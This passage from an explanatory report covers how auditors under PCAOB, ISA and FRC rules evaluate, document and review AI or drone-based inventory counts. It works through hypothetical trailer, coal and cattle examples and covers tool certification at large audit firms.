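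A correction modifies the file even if the total stays the same, as it would if the dealer's staff deleted 30 boxes and added 30 others. The PCAOB gives changing a date format as an example of a harmless modification, and improperly altering a product quantity as an example of one that makes information less reliable. Corrections can make a count more reliable, but the auditor can't tell whether they did without seeing the earlier version. The simplest test would be to get the original files directly from the drone firm and compare them with the dealer's.

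That comparison would show what the dealer changed, but not whether the drone firm had counted correctly. Paragraph .10A is about changes made by the company, so the drone firm's accuracy falls under the general requirement that evidence be reliable.

In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents the auditors of US public companies, asked the PCAOB to delay paragraph .10A by a year and leave the other amendments on schedule. It argued that the requirement was unclear and that firms could interpret it in a way that created large costs with little benefit. It also suggested that the PCAOB could rewrite the paragraph. When the SEC approved the amendments in August 2024, it encouraged the PCAOB to publish guidance, but eleven months later firms still had none in writing.

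The firms had an interest in avoiding the extra work, but the SEC's request shows that it wanted clarification too. The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group had the opposite concern, that auditors using these tools might rely too much on information from the company.

The PCAOB kept the date and the wording but softened how it would enforce the paragraph. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), issued that September, an auditor may not need to do the separate testing if there is "no more than a remote possibility" that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. The auditor judges this by considering the risk of material error, how important the information is to the audit, and the results of other procedures. The auditor still has to understand the source and the company's process in every case.

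Staff guidance followed on 1 October, as the PCAOB (2025) announced, and the Center for Audit Quality welcomed it. The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) gives three examples, none of which involves images:

- **Supplier invoices.** The expenses are low-risk and consist of many small transactions, and the company stores the invoices as it received them. The auditor does no separate testing.
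- **Cash receipts.** The company converts a daily feed from its bank and stores it in its own system. The auditor has to test the information, for instance by comparing some receipts with bank statements, or test the company's controls.
- **Tax rates.** The auditor compares the company's list of rates with those on the tax authorities' websites as part of recalculating its tax. This also satisfies paragraph .10A.

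A drone firm's count is more like the cash receipts than the invoices. A single count may support the dealer's entire £12 million of inventory, and the dealer's staff may have edited that count. Few auditors could conclude without checking that a harmful change was only a remote possibility. The tax example suggests a way to avoid duplicating work. If the auditor gets the photographs directly from the drone firm and has someone recount the inventory from them, the recount should also expose any significant change the dealer made to the total.

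### Applying the rules to each arrangement

The American rules that apply depend on who ran the tool and how the result reached the auditor.

| Who ran the tool | Main US requirement | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | General rules on reliability in AS 1105 | Check that the flight covered the site and that the tool counts accurately there |
| The company | AS 1105, paragraph .10 | Test the accuracy and completeness of the count, or the controls over them, and check that it is detailed enough |
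| A vendor the company hired, with files sent through the company | AS 1105, paragraph .10A, and Appendix A if the vendor is a specialist | Look for modifications, and evaluate the specialist's data, assumptions and methods |
| A vendor the auditor hired | AS 1210 if the vendor is a specialist | Assess the vendor's skill and objectivity, and evaluate its work |

When the company runs the tool, the inventory standards also require the auditor to treat the flight as the company's count. Managers' instructions should then specify the flight height, the yard boundary, the confidence threshold and the rules for corrections. The auditor can observe the reviewer deleting and adding marks, just as they would observe a count team on the ground. Test counts would still have to start from both the marks and the trailers in the yard.

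The PCAOB defines a specialist as a person or firm with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing. A surveyor who decides where the base of a coal heap lies is clearly a specialist. A pilot who flies the auditor's route and hands over the files is harder to classify, because the pilot mostly supplies pictures. A vendor that only runs a detector is also hard to classify, since the rules on a company's specialists exclude people whose skill is in information technology. The auditor has to know how the vendor turned the pictures into a number, whether or not the vendor counts as a specialist.

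If a company reporting under US rules had hired the surveyor at Aberthaw, the auditor would have had to consider the surveyor's qualifications and whether the company could influence the result. The auditor would have had to evaluate the survey points, the assumed base, the density and the method of calculating the volume. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the specialist is less skilled or the company has more influence over the result. If the company's managers had supplied the density, the auditor would have had to test it under the rules for managers' own estimates.

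An auditor who hires the specialist has a similar task under AS 1210 or its international counterpart, ISA 620, and remains responsible for the opinion. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) warns that such work is often highly technical and not entirely transparent to the auditor. Without proper oversight, the auditor may be more likely to miss a material error. For a coal heap, the auditor could ask for the base survey and the density samples, then check how much the tonnage changes under other plausible values. The auditor also needs to consider the vendor's objectivity if the vendor already works for the company.

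Sometimes a vendor sends its count directly to the auditor even though the company is paying. Paragraph .10A doesn't apply, because the company never handled the files, but the vendor still has an incentive to please the company. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) covers information from outside the company, and the source's reputation and its relationship with the company both affect reliability. AS 1105 also requires the auditor to evaluate the effect of any disclaimer, and a count that the vendor describes as indicative only is weak support for a £12 million balance.

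### When the auditor cannot rely on the count

An auditor who doubts a count has to do more work before considering the opinion. At the dealer's yard, this could mean flying over again on a clearer day, searching on foot for the missing serial numbers, or checking which trailers customers collected and paid for in January. The accounts may be correct even if the software is unreliable.

If the extra work confirms that 60 trailers are missing, the auditor asks the dealer to reduce inventory by £600,000. This reduction removes the error from the inventory figure, but the auditor still has to consider why the records were wrong, because theft or invented purchases could have affected other balances.

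If the dealer refuses to correct the error, the auditor compares it with materiality for the financial statements as a whole. If materiality is £550,000, higher than the £400,000 the auditor can accept for inventory alone, the error is material and the auditor has to modify the opinion. The type of modification depends on what is wrong and how far the problem extends.

| Problem | Material but limited in extent | Material and pervasive |
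|---|---|---|
| The statements contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the financial statements, or one part that makes up most of them. In a qualified opinion, the auditor concludes that the statements are fair except for the matter described. An adverse opinion means the statements as a whole are not fair, and a disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion. If fog ruined the photographs and the dealer sold most of the trailers before anyone could return, the auditor might never know whether the inventory was right. For a dealer whose main asset is trailers, that could well lead to a disclaimer.

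A bad count can also affect the next year's accounts, because companies calculate the cost of what they sold as opening inventory plus purchases minus closing inventory. If last year's closing figure was £600,000 too high, this year's costs will be too high and its profit too low by the same amount, even if this year's count is perfect. Under the PCAOB's AS 2510, a new auditor who did not see last year's count can test earlier transactions and review the old count records, provided that the current inventory is satisfactory. Saved photographs could help, because someone can use them to recount last year's yard.

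### Counting trees for a sustainability report

Companies also publish counts outside their financial statements, such as the number of trees they have planted. An accountant can provide assurance on such a figure under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for subjects other than historical financial information, or under ISSA 5000, its standard for sustainability reports. The IAASB issued ISSA 5000 in late 2024 and is tracking which jurisdictions adopt it.

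Both standards allow two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the level used in a financial audit, the accountant states an opinion that the figure is properly prepared in all material respects. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves a higher risk of missing an error. The accountant states only that nothing has come to light to suggest the figure is materially wrong.

Suppose a company reports planting a million trees on 400 hectares, or 2,500 per hectare. For reasonable assurance, the accountant might have people count the trees in a random sample of plots and project the result to the whole site. For limited assurance, the accountant might only need to read the planting contracts, compare the number of seedlings bought with the reported total, and measure the planted area on a satellite image. But if the image shows only 360 hectares, the same density gives 900,000 trees,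 and the accountant has to investigate the difference even under limited assurance.

The accountant also needs to know exactly what the company means by its figure. A seedling that died in its first summer still counts as planted, but a drone flying over the site a year later won't find it. The company has to state whether it is reporting trees planted or trees still alive before anyone can choose a way to count them.

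## How firms approve a tool, review its output and record corrections

A central team at the audit firm usually builds the counting software and tests it on other yards. The auditor in the dealer's yard has to decide whether it worked there. Standards on quality management divide the responsibility between the firm and the partner who leads the audit. The FRC has published guidance on applying these standards to AI tools, though none of its worked examples is a count.

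### What the firm and the partner have to do

ISQM 1 is the international standard on how an audit firm manages quality. Its UK edition requires the firm to have a system that provides reasonable assurance that its people follow professional standards. The firm must obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it, make sure staff use it properly, and document how it deals with the risk of failing to do these things. A firm that gives its auditors a trailer detector therefore needs reason to believe that the detector can count trailers.

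For each audit, ISA 220 gives the engagement partner, who leads the audit and is responsible for the report, overall responsibility for quality. The partner has to direct and supervise the team and review its work. The partner can draw on the firm's tests of the detector, but those tests can't establish whether the drone covered the whole yard in that audit.

ISA 230 requires an audit file that lets an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its conclusions. The file must also identify the items tested, who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both. A note reading "1,208 trailers per drone survey" would not meet these requirements.

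In the United States, AS 1201 makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the team, and AS 1215 sets a similar test for the audit file. QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality control standard for firms, takes effect on 15 December 2026. Until then, firms follow standards that the accounting profession wrote before the PCAOB existed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. QC 1000 was due to take effect a year earlier, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed it after some firms had trouble implementing it. The SEC approved amendments to the standard on 2 November 2026, according to Bramwell's (2026) *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

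The PCAOB (2026) lists several amendments that could affect counting tools. When a firm decides whether its quality system has a deficiency, it can consider other safeguards against the same risk. Weak testing of a detector might therefore be acceptable if thorough recounts make up for it. If a firm finds a deficiency in one audit, it has to look for similar problems in other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion. A detector that missed 90 of 1,200 trailers would probably meet that condition, so the firm would have to check the other yards where it had used the same detector.

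The amendments also cut the time that firms must keep quality control records from seven years to five, while AS 1215 requires firms to keep audit files for seven. If a firm treats records of its tests of a detector as quality control records, it could destroy them two years before an audit file that refers to them. To avoid this, the firm can keep the test records for as long as it keeps any audit file that relies on them.

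Another new standard, AS 2901, takes effect on the same day and covers deficiencies discovered after the auditor issues the report, according to Thomson Reuters' *What to know about the new PCAOB auditing standards*. It could apply if a firm learned in May that the detector version it used in January missed trailers under snow.

### Why a person stays responsible

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor is always accountable, whatever tools the firm uses. By "human auditor", the FRC means audit firms and Responsible Individuals, the people a firm authorises to sign audit reports in the UK.

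An audit opinion is a judgement that someone must be able to defend. A regulator can question a partner, fine a firm or stop either from auditing, but it can't do any of this to a detector. The vendor did not sign the opinion that investors rely on, though it might owe the audit firm compensation under their contract.

The auditor also decides whether to use the software, draws the boundary of the area to count and sees the rest of the evidence. If the blame for a wrong count passed to the vendor, auditors would have less reason to look for errors that they are best placed to notice.

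But making partners responsible doesn't enable them to find errors. A partner who sees only a total and a reviewer's initials can't tell whether anyone looked behind the workshop, so the partner needs a record of what the reviewer did. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB set up a "Super Intelligence Unit" in its enforcement division in November 2026. The unit may well examine how auditors relied on AI, so American partners may soon need the record for that reason too.

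### What to keep centrally and what to put on the file

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) sets out what firms should document about AI tools. It covers deep learning as well as language models, so it applies to a detector that only counts objects in photographs. It adds no new requirements, and the FRC will assess firms only against the standards. A firm can therefore depart from the guidance without breaking a rule, but it may have to explain how else it met the standards.

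| Subject | Kept centrally | On the audit file | If the firm bought the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does and how it helps to assess risk or provide evidence | A short description and the purpose in this audit | No change |
| Suitability | Criteria for using the tool | The team's check against the criteria, and how it made sure the input was complete and accurate | No change |
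| Development | Choice of model, training data, treatment of bias, history of versions | Version, settings and data used | The firm may not get the full history, but should know which versions the vendor supports and how it updates them |
| Reliability | Certification steps, including tests | Evidence that the firm approved the tool | The firm may rely on independent assurance |
| Use of results | Training on how to interpret the output and avoid automation bias | How the team used the output to reach its conclusion | The vendor or the firm may write the training |

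A firm can keep more of a tool's documentation centrally when many audit teams use the tool, but more belongs on the audit file when the tool is unusual. The firm can also keep the approval centrally for a tool that every team may use. If the firm's systems block every version except the latest approved one, the team can leave the version number off the file, but anyone repeating the count later would have to work out the version from the date.

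Some bought tools change continuously and have no version numbers. The FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures that such a tool remains suitable, but lets the firm choose the method. For a counting app that runs on a vendor's servers, the auditor could upload a few test photographs with known counts on the same day as the photographs of the yard. If the app counted the trailers in the test photographs correctly in December but missed a tenth of them in January, the auditor would know that something had changed.

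Independent assurance on a bought detector has limits too, because it may be based on photographs from a different drone, camera or kind of site. A firm that relies on the vendor's assurance report should still test the detector on a few yards from its own audits.

The guidance allows for less documentation when people check everything a tool produces. The FRC gives the example of a language model that researches a company's business and cites its sources, and a team that checks every statement against those sources. If an auditor recounts all 55 vehicles in a yard without seeing the software's marks, the recount can serve as the evidence, and the file needs much less about the software.

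The guidance also includes an example about journals, the entries in a company's ledger. An AI tool flags some journals because their amounts are unusual for their description. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, which makes them suspect other journals with the same description that the tool did not flag. Those turn out to have the wrong descriptions, although the transactions are genuine. A reviewer of a count could reason similarly. If the first four missed trailers were all dark ones in the shade of a building, the reviewer should add those four to the count and also search the other shaded areas.

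### How the six largest firms certify their tools

In 2024 the FRC examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated tools and techniques, the technology they use to assess risk or obtain audit evidence. It published its findings in its *Thematic Review* (2025). Certification here includes deciding to get a tool, testing it before release, and monitoring it afterwards.

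All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing the output with what they expected or by reviewing the code. Reviewing the code is little use for a detector, because most of a detector's errors come from its training. The firm has to run the detector instead on photographs in which somebody has established the true number of items.

The firms were less consistent about documentation. Some had no formal policy for parts of the process, and only two recorded a tool's limitations in the certification papers. The others said they covered limitations in training and guidance where relevant. Reviewers should have a counting tool's limitations in front of them during the count, because they can use a limitation such as "misses trailers under trees" to decide where to search.

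Some firms exempted tools that only a few audit teams used and left those teams to certify them. These tools were mainly data analysis routines, but a drone counter that three teams use for livestock clients could be exempted too. Most firms required these teams to complete a form and keep it on the audit file, but the FRC found that the wording of some forms suggested they were optional. A small team that certifies its own counter may have too few photographs with known counts to test it properly.

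Monitoring was the weakest part. The firms mostly tracked how many teams used their more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, although some planned to. One firm reported usage against targets. A usage target for a counting tool could do harm if it encouraged a team to fly a drone over a wooded yard where walking would work better.

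The firms also rarely monitored whether teams were using the current version of a tool. They relied on controls such as removing old versions from staff computers, which is reasonable if the controls work.

Firms usually recertified a tool when somebody changed it, but they tended to rely on the tool's owner to notice that a change required recertification. Two firms asked owners to confirm every year that nothing significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years. A detector can become less accurate without any change to its software, for instance when the firm buys drones with a different camera, and a rule based only on software updates would miss this.

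The firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not address the additional risks of AI, and the FRC urged them to make changes as soon as possible. The review's evidence dates from 2024, so some firms may have made these changes since. It shows what processes the firms had but gives no error rates for any tool, so a reader can't infer that a certified counter is accurate.

### The 2026 guidance

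The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers systems built on large language models, including agentic systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. It covers a system in which a language model runs a detector, compares the total with the books and drafts a conclusion, but not a detector used alone. It probably also covers a vision-language model that counts trailers directly, although the FRC defines language models only in terms of text. The guidance can still help auditors think about the risks of a stand-alone detector, but applying it to one extends it beyond its scope.

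The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds:

- **Deficient output.** The result is wrong, because of the tool or because of what someone put into it. The detector misses 40 trailers, or the auditor draws the boundary in the wrong place.
- **Misuse of output.** The result is right but the auditor misunderstands it, for instance by treating a count of trailers in the yard as evidence that the dealer owns them.
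- **Non-compliant methodology.** The firm's own instructions permit an approach that does not meet the standards. A manual might let teams replace attendance at the count with a drone flight just to save money.

Better software would help only with deficient output. Small errors can also grow as one part of a system passes its results to another, which the FRC calls amplification risk. Suppose an agentic system investigates a difference only if it exceeds 40 trailers. The books list 1,200 and the yard holds 1,157, a difference of 43. If the detector counts five sheds as trailers, an error the auditor could easily accept in the count itself, the difference falls to 38 and the system wrongly closes the matter without investigating.

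A firm can reduce the risk of deficient output through system design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review. For the trailer detector, these could mean planning flights to photograph every row from two sides, testing the tool on yards with known counts, banning its use in snow, and having a person check the marks. Reducing the risk of misuse requires training and review by other team members. To keep the methodology compliant, the people who write the firm's audit manual need to work with the tool's developers.

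### Testing the tool or reviewing its output

The FRC lets firms substitute some testing for review, or some review for testing. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If users can change how the tool behaves, central tests give less confidence and the review may need to be more extensive. A firm that tests its detector at a threshold of 0.3 learns little about how it performs for an audit team that sets it to 0.8. The firm can fix the threshold for everyone or require a fuller recount from teams that change it.

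The guidance gives two examples at different points on this scale. In one, a language model summarises board minutes that the auditor must still read, so the firm can certify a model that sometimes leaves things out. In the other, a tool picks out contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue and nobody reviews the individual classifications, so the firm relies on the tool performing in use as it did in tests. A counting tool would be close to the first example if auditors recounted everything, and close to the second if they only looked quickly at the total.

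Reviewers are better at catching false counts than missed items, so when the firm certifies a detector, it should require the detector to miss very few items but can tolerate more false counts. The FRC gives this some support by suggesting stricter rules for tools whose errors reviewers may not reliably catch.

The firm should also test the detector and the reviewer together, because the threshold that gives the best raw count may not give the best count after review. The tests should include difficult cases, such as closely parked trailers, long shadows and low light. An empty yard is also an easy and useful test, because some vision-language models often count things that are not there.

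### Small errors in a complete count

The FRC accepts that a firm may sometimes tolerate a higher risk of deficient output. An AI procedure that works properly may reduce audit risk much more than the alternatives, so the firm can choose it even if it produces more errors, provided the expected audit risk is still lower overall. A count of a whole inventory is a good test of this argument, because it covers everything but may contain a small error in every image.

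A hypothetical feedlot lists 20,000 cattle in its books, 100 in each of 200 pens. The auditor can accept an error of 300. Four pens are actually empty, so the books overstate the herd by 400. An auditor who counts 25 randomly chosen pens perfectly has a 58% chance of visiting none of the four. Software that counts the cattle in photographs of all 200 pens gives much better protection here, even though it is typically wrong by two animals per pen, because it would still show the four pens as almost empty.

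The error in the total, however, depends on whether the errors in individual pens tend to go the same way. If the errors in the 200 pens are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of two animals, the total has a standard deviation of 2 × √200, or about 28. In 95 cases out of 100, the total would be within about 55 of the true number, well inside the 300 that the auditor can accept. If the software instead marks two water troughs as cattle in every pen, the total is 2 × 200 = 400 too high.

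With that overcount, the software would count 20,000 cattle, so an auditor who compared only the totals would miss the four empty pens. Comparing the count with the books pen by pen would reveal them. But if every pen held 98 cattle while the books listed 100, the software would count 100 in each, and even a pen-by-pen comparison would not reveal the shortage.

The FRC's argument works for a complete count when the errors are small and mostly offset each other. It fails in this feedlot once the average error exceeds 1.5 animals a pen in the same direction, because the total is then off by more than 300. The auditor can check for such an error by recounting a random sample of pens, and 25 accurate recounts would almost certainly reveal an average error of two animals. Photographing every pen and recounting a few would then leave less audit risk than only visiting 25 pens.

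The FRC notes that AI procedures can cover whole populations but give less conclusive evidence about each item, and that it may be impossible to quantify how persuasive they are compared with traditional tests. Quantifying this is easier for counting than for summarising minutes or contracts, because people can establish the true number in some of the images. A firm that wants to use this argument for a count should therefore provide the figures.

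### The record of one corrected count

Suppose the dealer's books list 1,200 trailers at 31 December and the auditor flies a drone over the yard that morning. The software draws 1,260 boxes. A reviewer removes 56 and adds four, which gives a corrected count of 1,208. A colleague then recounts a random quarter of the yard without seeing the software's marks or either total. The table records this invented count and the basis for each entry.

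| Entry | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Trailer detector 4.2, on the firm's approved list | 2025 guidance |
| Images | 312 photographs, taken from 10:05 to 10:40, which the auditor copied from the drone | ISA 230 and 2025 guidance |
| Coverage | Flight path compared with the site plan, including the ground behind the workshop | 2025 guidance on complete input |
| Settings | Confidence threshold 0.3, overlap limit 0.5, map of the boundary | 2025 guidance |
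| Original count | 1,260, saved with all boxes before any edit | Inferred |
| Edits | 56 removals and four additions, each with its reason, author and time | Inferred, though ISA 230 requires the author and date of the work |
| Independent recount | Ten of 40 grid squares, with the recounter's own marks | ISA 230, if the team does a recount |
| Conclusion | Estimate of 1,200 trailers, consistent with the books, with ownership tested separately | ISA 230 and 2025 guidance |

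Neither the standards nor the guidance expressly requires an independent recount. The FRC suggests only that a review may involve forming an independent view and comparing it with some or all of the tool's output. If a team does a recount and relies on it, the team must include the recount in the file.

The basis for keeping the original count is also indirect. The first 1,260 boxes are the result of running the tool, and an experienced auditor could not understand the 60 corrections without them. A firm could argue that the boxes were only a superseded draft, which ISA 230 lets auditors leave off the file, but saving them takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to rely on that exception.

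A log of the edits might look like this:

| Box | Grid square | Change | Reason | Author and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | C4 | Removed | Storage shed, checked on foot | Reviewer A, 14:02 |
| 0893 | F2 | Removed | Same trailer as box 0892 | Reviewer A, 14:19 |
| 1261 | H5 | Added | Trailer partly under the workshop roof | Reviewer A, 14:31 |

The reasons help the firm as well as the partner. If 30 of the 56 removals were duplicate boxes, the overlap limit may be wrong, and the central team can correct it before the next audit. The log would also give firms some of the quality information that the six largest firms were not collecting in 2024.

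In the ten recounted squares, a quarter of the yard, the colleague finds three boxes that are not on trailers and one trailer without a box. The corrected count is therefore two too high in those squares, which projects to eight for the whole yard and lowers the estimate from 1,208 to 1,200. If each of the four errors was in a different square, the 95% interval is about 16 trailers either way. At the lower end, the books would overstate the inventory by 16 trailers, which is within the 40 the auditor can accept.

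The record should also show when the reviewer finished and when they first saw the figure in the books. Without both times, nobody can rule out that the reviewer stopped once the numbers matched. This too is an inference from how corrections can go wrong, and no standard requires it.

Repeated runs of the software raise a similar problem. The FRC leaves auditors to judge whether to document every run or only the last. That is sensible for a tool that drafts text, but with a counting tool, someone could try five detection thresholds and keep the count closest to the books. The auditor should therefore record every run that produced a total and the reason for choosing one.

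The 312 photographs do not have to be in the audit file if the firm stores them safely elsewhere. The audit file can hold a hash of each photograph, a short code calculated from the image. If anyone later changes the image, its new hash will not match the one in the audit file.

### When review becomes a formality

One objection is that these procedures don't ensure that the reviewer checks the output. The software is usually right and the work is dull, and the file shows the same initials whether the reviewer searched every row or just clicked "approve" 1,200 times. The experiments on image search partly support this objection, because people miss rare items and can be misled by a machine's marks. If review is only a formality, keeping a person accountable may achieve little beyond providing someone to blame.

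The FRC expects reviewers to be competent in the subject, to know the tool's typical errors and to be aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak defence, because a tired reviewer who knows about the bias can still accept the tool's count. The FRC's suggestion of an independent view is stronger, because the reviewer has to produce their own count. This takes longer, so a firm might limit it to a sample of the images.

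The guidance does not require firms to check every result. In its contract example, the firm does not review each item and relies more on tests. A firm that knows its reviewers do not improve the results could do the same if the detector is accurate enough on its own. This would be better than counting an ineffective review as a safeguard.

Firms can also test whether reviewers are checking the software's boxes. A log showing that someone accepted 1,260 boxes in four minutes, about a fifth of a second each, is good evidence that they weren't. A more direct test is to hide 20 correct boxes before the review and count how many of those trailers the reviewer adds back. The firm then restores any that are still missing before it finalises the count. If the reviewer finds eight, the rate is 40%, though with only 20 hidden boxes the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Results from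 50 audits would narrow that range considerably. The measured rate will probably be too high, because the software had found the hidden trailers, and the ones it misses are often harder for people to see as well.
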